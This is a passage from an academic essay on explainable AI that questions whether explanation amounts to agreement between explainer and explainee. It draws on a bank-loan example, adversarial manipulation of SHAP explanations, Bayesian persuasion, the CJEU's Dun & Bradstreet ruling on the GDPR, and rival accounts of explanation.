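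This describes her position correctly, but it gives the explainer almost no role. Suppose the clerk hands her a printout of the rule while wrongly believing that her income was the problem. She sees from the printout that the postcode decided it, but she can't convince him. She now understands the refusal and disagrees with the person explaining it. It doesn't help to treat the bank as the real explainer and the clerk as its messenger, because the rule makes her right, and she would be just as right if everyone at the bank had misremembered it. The defence has replaced agreement with the explainer with a true belief about the model.

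Research on conversation also only partly supports the premise. Rohlfing and colleagues describe some theories in which people who talk to each other become more alike in how they speak and think, and others in which they work toward a shared goal and complement each other instead of copying each other. They cite an experiment in which pairs who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. Interaction helped a great deal, but the experiment does not show that it helped by making the partners think alike. Rohlfing and colleagues also say that findings about conversation in general still need to be checked for explanations.

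### Agreement without understanding

Even if the first three premises were true, they would show only that a successful explanation requires alignment. To show that explanation is alignment, they would also have to show that alignment is enough for an explanation. But two parties can agree in several ways without either having explained anything.

Two parties may agree on a false explanation, as the clerk and the woman did when they both blamed her income. A defender of the alignment view can require the shared explanation to be true, but then something other than the agreement has to make it true.

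The woman may also agree out of deference. She assumes that the bank knows its business, so she adopts its list of features and can repeat its reasons. But she can't say whether it would lend to her brother, who has a good income and high debt and lives in a low-default area. The defender can reply that she has learned the bank's words but not its definition of relevance. That seems right, but to tell the difference we have to ask her to predict other decisions, which tests her understanding, not her agreement.

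People may defer to an explainer partly out of politeness. Rohlfing and colleagues note that an explainee at some point comes under pressure to show that she has understood, and suggest that this pressure may be weaker with a machine. They cite a study in which students asked more questions when they learned with a robot than with a human teacher. If so, people might be more willing to tell a machine that they don't understand, although the experiments on misplaced trust show that they also accept many of its mistakes.

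### Explainers with opposed interests

The alignment view faces its hardest cases when the explainer benefits from a particular kind of agreement. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may challenge it. Such a bank wants an explanation that nobody can contest.

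It can get one without lying, by choosing the explanation method, its settings, the data it uses for comparison, and even the model, since several may be equally accurate. Bordt and colleagues show how widely explanations can vary with these choices. In a well-known German credit dataset with 20 features, a common type of model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. On a diabetes dataset, two types of model agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched.

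The loan example has the same weakness. If the bank calculates SHAP values by comparing the refused woman only with applicants from outside the low-default areas, the rule refuses everyone in the comparison. All three features then score 0, including her postcode, which previously scored −0.46.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly, for example by checking on independent data whether it treats groups equally. This is good advice for a regulator, but it helps the woman less, because she cannot run thousands of tests and wants to know about her own case. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism does not apply to models simple enough to read, though they know of no research on such models in adversarial settings.

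Selective disclosure can influence even people who reason perfectly. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics in which a sender influences a receiver by deciding in advance what to reveal in which circumstances. The receiver knows this policy and updates her beliefs correctly, so her possible beliefs after the message must average out to her belief before it. Within that limit, the sender can choose whichever policy suits the sender best.

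Suppose 30 of every 100 people the bank refuses because of their postcodes live in areas with current default figures, and the other 70 live in areas with outdated ones. The applicants know these proportions. Each will complain if she thinks her area's figures are more likely to be outdated than current.

| The bank's policy | Complaints per 100 |
|---|---|
| Tell nobody the date of the figures | 100 |
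| Tell everybody | 70 |
| Tell only 40 of the 70 with outdated figures | 40 |

Under the last policy, 60 people get a letter that names the postcode but no date. Half of them live in areas with current figures, so each correctly puts the chance at 0.5 and does not complain. The average belief is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, as it was at the start. Every letter is true, and the bank has avoided 30 complaints that full disclosure would have caused.

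The defender can answer that these 60 people are not fully aligned with the bank, because the bank knows the date of the figures and they do not. But Baber and colleagues' account requires only that the explainee's view overlap with part of the explainer's, and in an adversarial setting the bank chooses which part.

Partial explanations can also do harm without any intention to mislead. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, consider customers who change something about themselves to get a cheaper insurance premium after seeing a simplified version of the insurer's model. Let g be the true model, f the simplified one, x₀ the customer's present features and x her features after a change. To be sure that no customer ends up worse off, whatever her costs, the simplified model must satisfy

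f(x₀) − f(x) ≤ g(x₀) − g(x)

for every change that would really lower her premium. In words, it must never exaggerate the saving. SHAP and LIME do not guarantee this. If an explanation suggests that a tracking device will save a driver €200, when it costs €100 and really saves €80, she will buy it and lose €20.

Vo and colleagues prefer explanations that recommend a specific change and state the resulting premium, so the driver can see that the device is not worth buying. They prove that such recommendations never leave people worse off if people either follow them or change nothing. These explanations protect the driver even if she and the insurer have not agreed on what is relevant, because she doesn't need to know how the insurer weighs each factor. But leaving people no worse off is a low standard, and an explanation that meets it can still hide a bias.

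### The refused phone contract

Courts have had to decide what an explainer owes an explainee whose interests oppose its own. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the judgment as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The firm sent CK a score that suggested very good credit and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. It argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. An Austrian court ruled against the firm in 2019, but the enforcement authority declined to enforce the decision, and CK went to court again.

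An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the firm should give CK the data it had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), took a different approach. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. Bordt and colleagues had written in 2022 that the courts had yet to settle whether the GDPR required explanations. The Court held that it does, and that the person can require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in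 using their personal data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile. It added several details:

- The explanation must give relevant information in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form.
- The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the automated decision used.
- Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.
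- The complexity of the processing does not excuse the firm from explaining it.
- For profiling like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.
- If the firm believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

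The Court's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), goes slightly further on the second point, saying that the person must also understand how the firm used the data. The Court also held that the firm must explain any difference between the real profile and the result it had sent CK.

The Court compared the word for "meaningful" in different language versions of the GDPR and found that some stress usefulness or relevance, others importance, and others also intelligibility. It treated these meanings as complementary. But the words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must describe what the system did, so a relevant and intelligible explanation of a different procedure would not be enough.

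The judgment doesn't require CK to agree with the firm about what matters. The Court says the main purpose of the right is to let people express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it. A defender of alignment can fairly respond that a useful dispute needs some common ground, because CK can't argue against the firm's reasons until both sides accept what those reasons were. On that view, though, the purpose of aligning on the facts is still to help CK contest the decision.

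The ruling does not resolve some of Bordt and colleagues' worries. If a firm may explain a score with a counterfactual and has a hundred to choose from, it can still choose the one least useful in court. The Vienna court also asked whether CK must be able to check the explanation's accuracy herself, and the Luxembourg court did not require this in its answer.

### Whether a system can be one of the parties

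Alignment needs two parties with views about relevance, and the bank's rule uses postcodes without having any view about whether they matter. Omar and AlAhmad (2026) make a similar argument about AI in general in *A Peircean framework for explainable and human-centred artificial intelligence*. They draw on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that a sign gets its significance from interpretation. They argue that an AI's output can serve as a sign and suggest a hypothesis, but people and institutions interpret it, weigh the evidence and take responsibility. They therefore call AI a "technological mediator" in human inquiry. Their proposal is philosophical, and they ran no experiments.

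One reply is that a party to alignment needs only a situation model and a policy. In the bank's rule, the three features work like a situation model and the condition for approval works like a policy, and a person can match or fail to match these. That is enough for agreement on what the model used, but not on why postcodes matter, because the rule contains no reason for using them.

Another reply is that the bank is the party and the rule is its tool. The bank does have reasons, and a good argument might change its mind. But its staff can be wrong about their own system, so the woman could be aligned with the bank and still be mistaken about the rule.

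Conversational systems are a less clear case. In *Clarity in Complexity*, Gagnon, DeRegt and Lapointe argue from a review of 114 papers that explainability arises in the interaction between an AI and its users, who build the meaning of an explanation together. A language model can state a reason and, when a user objects, offer a better one. But those reasons may have had nothing to do with its original output, and the experiments with models' explanations of their own answers gave mixed results. So a system can take part in a conversation as a party would while we remain unsure whether it has a view of its own.

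### Other accounts of explanation

Four rival accounts give different standards for deciding whether the bank has explained its refusal:

| Account | The bank has succeeded when the woman... |
|---|---|
| Transmission | has received true facts about how the rule decided her case |
| Teaching | can work out the bank's decisions without further help |
| Joint construction | understands what she and the bank together found that she needed to understand |
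| Contestation | knows enough to challenge the decision effectively |

Rohlfing and colleagues criticise the transmission view for treating explainees as interchangeable, as if anyone who received the information would understand it and could act on it. But treating them this way has advantages. If the bank must give the same true account to everyone in the same position, applicants can compare letters, an auditor can check them against the rule, and the bank cannot tailor its explanation to each reader. The bank with outdated figures profited from giving some people more information than others.

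On the transmission view, the hard part is deciding which facts to send. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes explanation as a transfer of information, often to correct an imbalance in knowledge. It adds that the parties select and judge explanations against shared beliefs and may need several rounds. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, the explainer likewise leaves out causes that the explainee probably knows already. With these additions, the transmission view needs an account of relevance to the explainee, but it still doesn't need the two parties to agree on what ought to count as relevant.

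Teaching has a better test of success than agreement does. Developmental psychologists use "scaffolding" to mean help that lets a learner do something slightly beyond their unaided ability, and that the teacher withdraws once the learner can manage alone. The woman has learned the rule if she can predict decisions about her friends after the clerk has hung up, whether or not she agrees with it. Teaching also describes the grandmasters' sessions with AlphaZero's puzzles better than mutual alignment does, since only the grandmasters were supposed to change.

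However, a teacher has to know the subject. Rohlfing and colleagues cite early work on scaffolding which held that a tutor needs a theory of the task, but the developers of a large neural network may have no good theory of how it reaches its outputs. Treating explanation as teaching also suggests the wrong attitude to disagreement. A bank that treats the woman's complaint about its ten-year-old figures as a pupil's mistake will not check the figures.

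Rohlfing and colleagues themselves propose joint construction. They object that researchers usually assume the gap in someone's knowledge is fixed before the conversation starts, when in everyday life people often discover what they need to know while talking. The woman might begin by asking why the bank refused her, learn about the postcode, and realise that she really wants to know whether other lenders use the same map.

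Their formal version describes one moment of such a conversation, t. The explainer cannot observe the explainee's understanding, so the explainer forms an estimate, M[t], from her questions and reactions. G[t] is what the explainer currently thinks the explainee should understand. The explainer monitors the difference between G[t] and M[t] and chooses the next step to reduce it. Both G[t] and M[t] can change during the conversation. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) applies the same ideas to language models. A model would monitor a person's understanding by asking questions that expose gaps in the person's knowledge, then adjust how much help it gives.

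This is close to alignment, but the target, G[t], is what the woman should understand, which may be much less than the bank knows and need not include the bank's opinion of postcodes. Joint construction therefore avoids the objection to the third premise. It does less well when interests conflict, because it assumes that both people want the explainee to understand. A bank could monitor her just as closely to find out when she has stopped asking questions. The formal version is also more one-sided than the theory, since it gives only the explainer a goal. Rohlfing and colleagues also say that evidence is lacking on which kinds of scaffolding people use when they explain.

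The contestation view is suited to cases of conflict. A well-informed objection counts as a success on this view, but as a failure to agree on the alignment view. The contestation view also implies that the bank's explanation does not succeed merely by stopping complaints. But many explainees have nothing to contest, such as an engineer looking for a fault or a grandmaster studying AlphaZero. The neighbour with high debt would also want an explanation if she knew that her own explanation was wrong.

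### Aims that depend on other aims

These accounts may describe different aims that depend on one another. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) objects to treating the field's many aims as separate and equally important. It proposes a graph with an arrow from one aim to another when the first must be met before anyone can meaningfully pursue the second. Trust and accountability then depend on more basic aims such as faithfulness and robustness. In the paper's example of a compulsory audit, legal compliance and informed consent depend on properties of the system such as fairness. Auditors can establish those properties only if they can access the explanations, understand them and learn something about the system from them.

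The arrows come from a literature review and the judgment of computer scientists and philosophers. The paper says that other experts could draw different graphs and that nobody has tested these ones on a large scale. Bove and colleagues, however, reach a similar view about faithfulness by different reasoning. They want developers to assess it first, because this can be done without users and because other faults are hard to diagnose until faithfulness has been checked. They also acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on how to define or measure it.

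The idea that trust depends on faithfulness makes more sense as a claim about when trust is justified. It would be false as a claim about psychology, since people often trust explanations that are wrong. Agreement on relevance depends on faithfulness in the same way. People can agree on relevance without a faithful explanation, but they would be unwise to rely on that agreement.

Faithfulness is more basic, but it is not sufficient. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK its exact formula, that explanation would have been as faithful as possible, but under the Court's ruling the company would still have had to give her an explanation she could understand.
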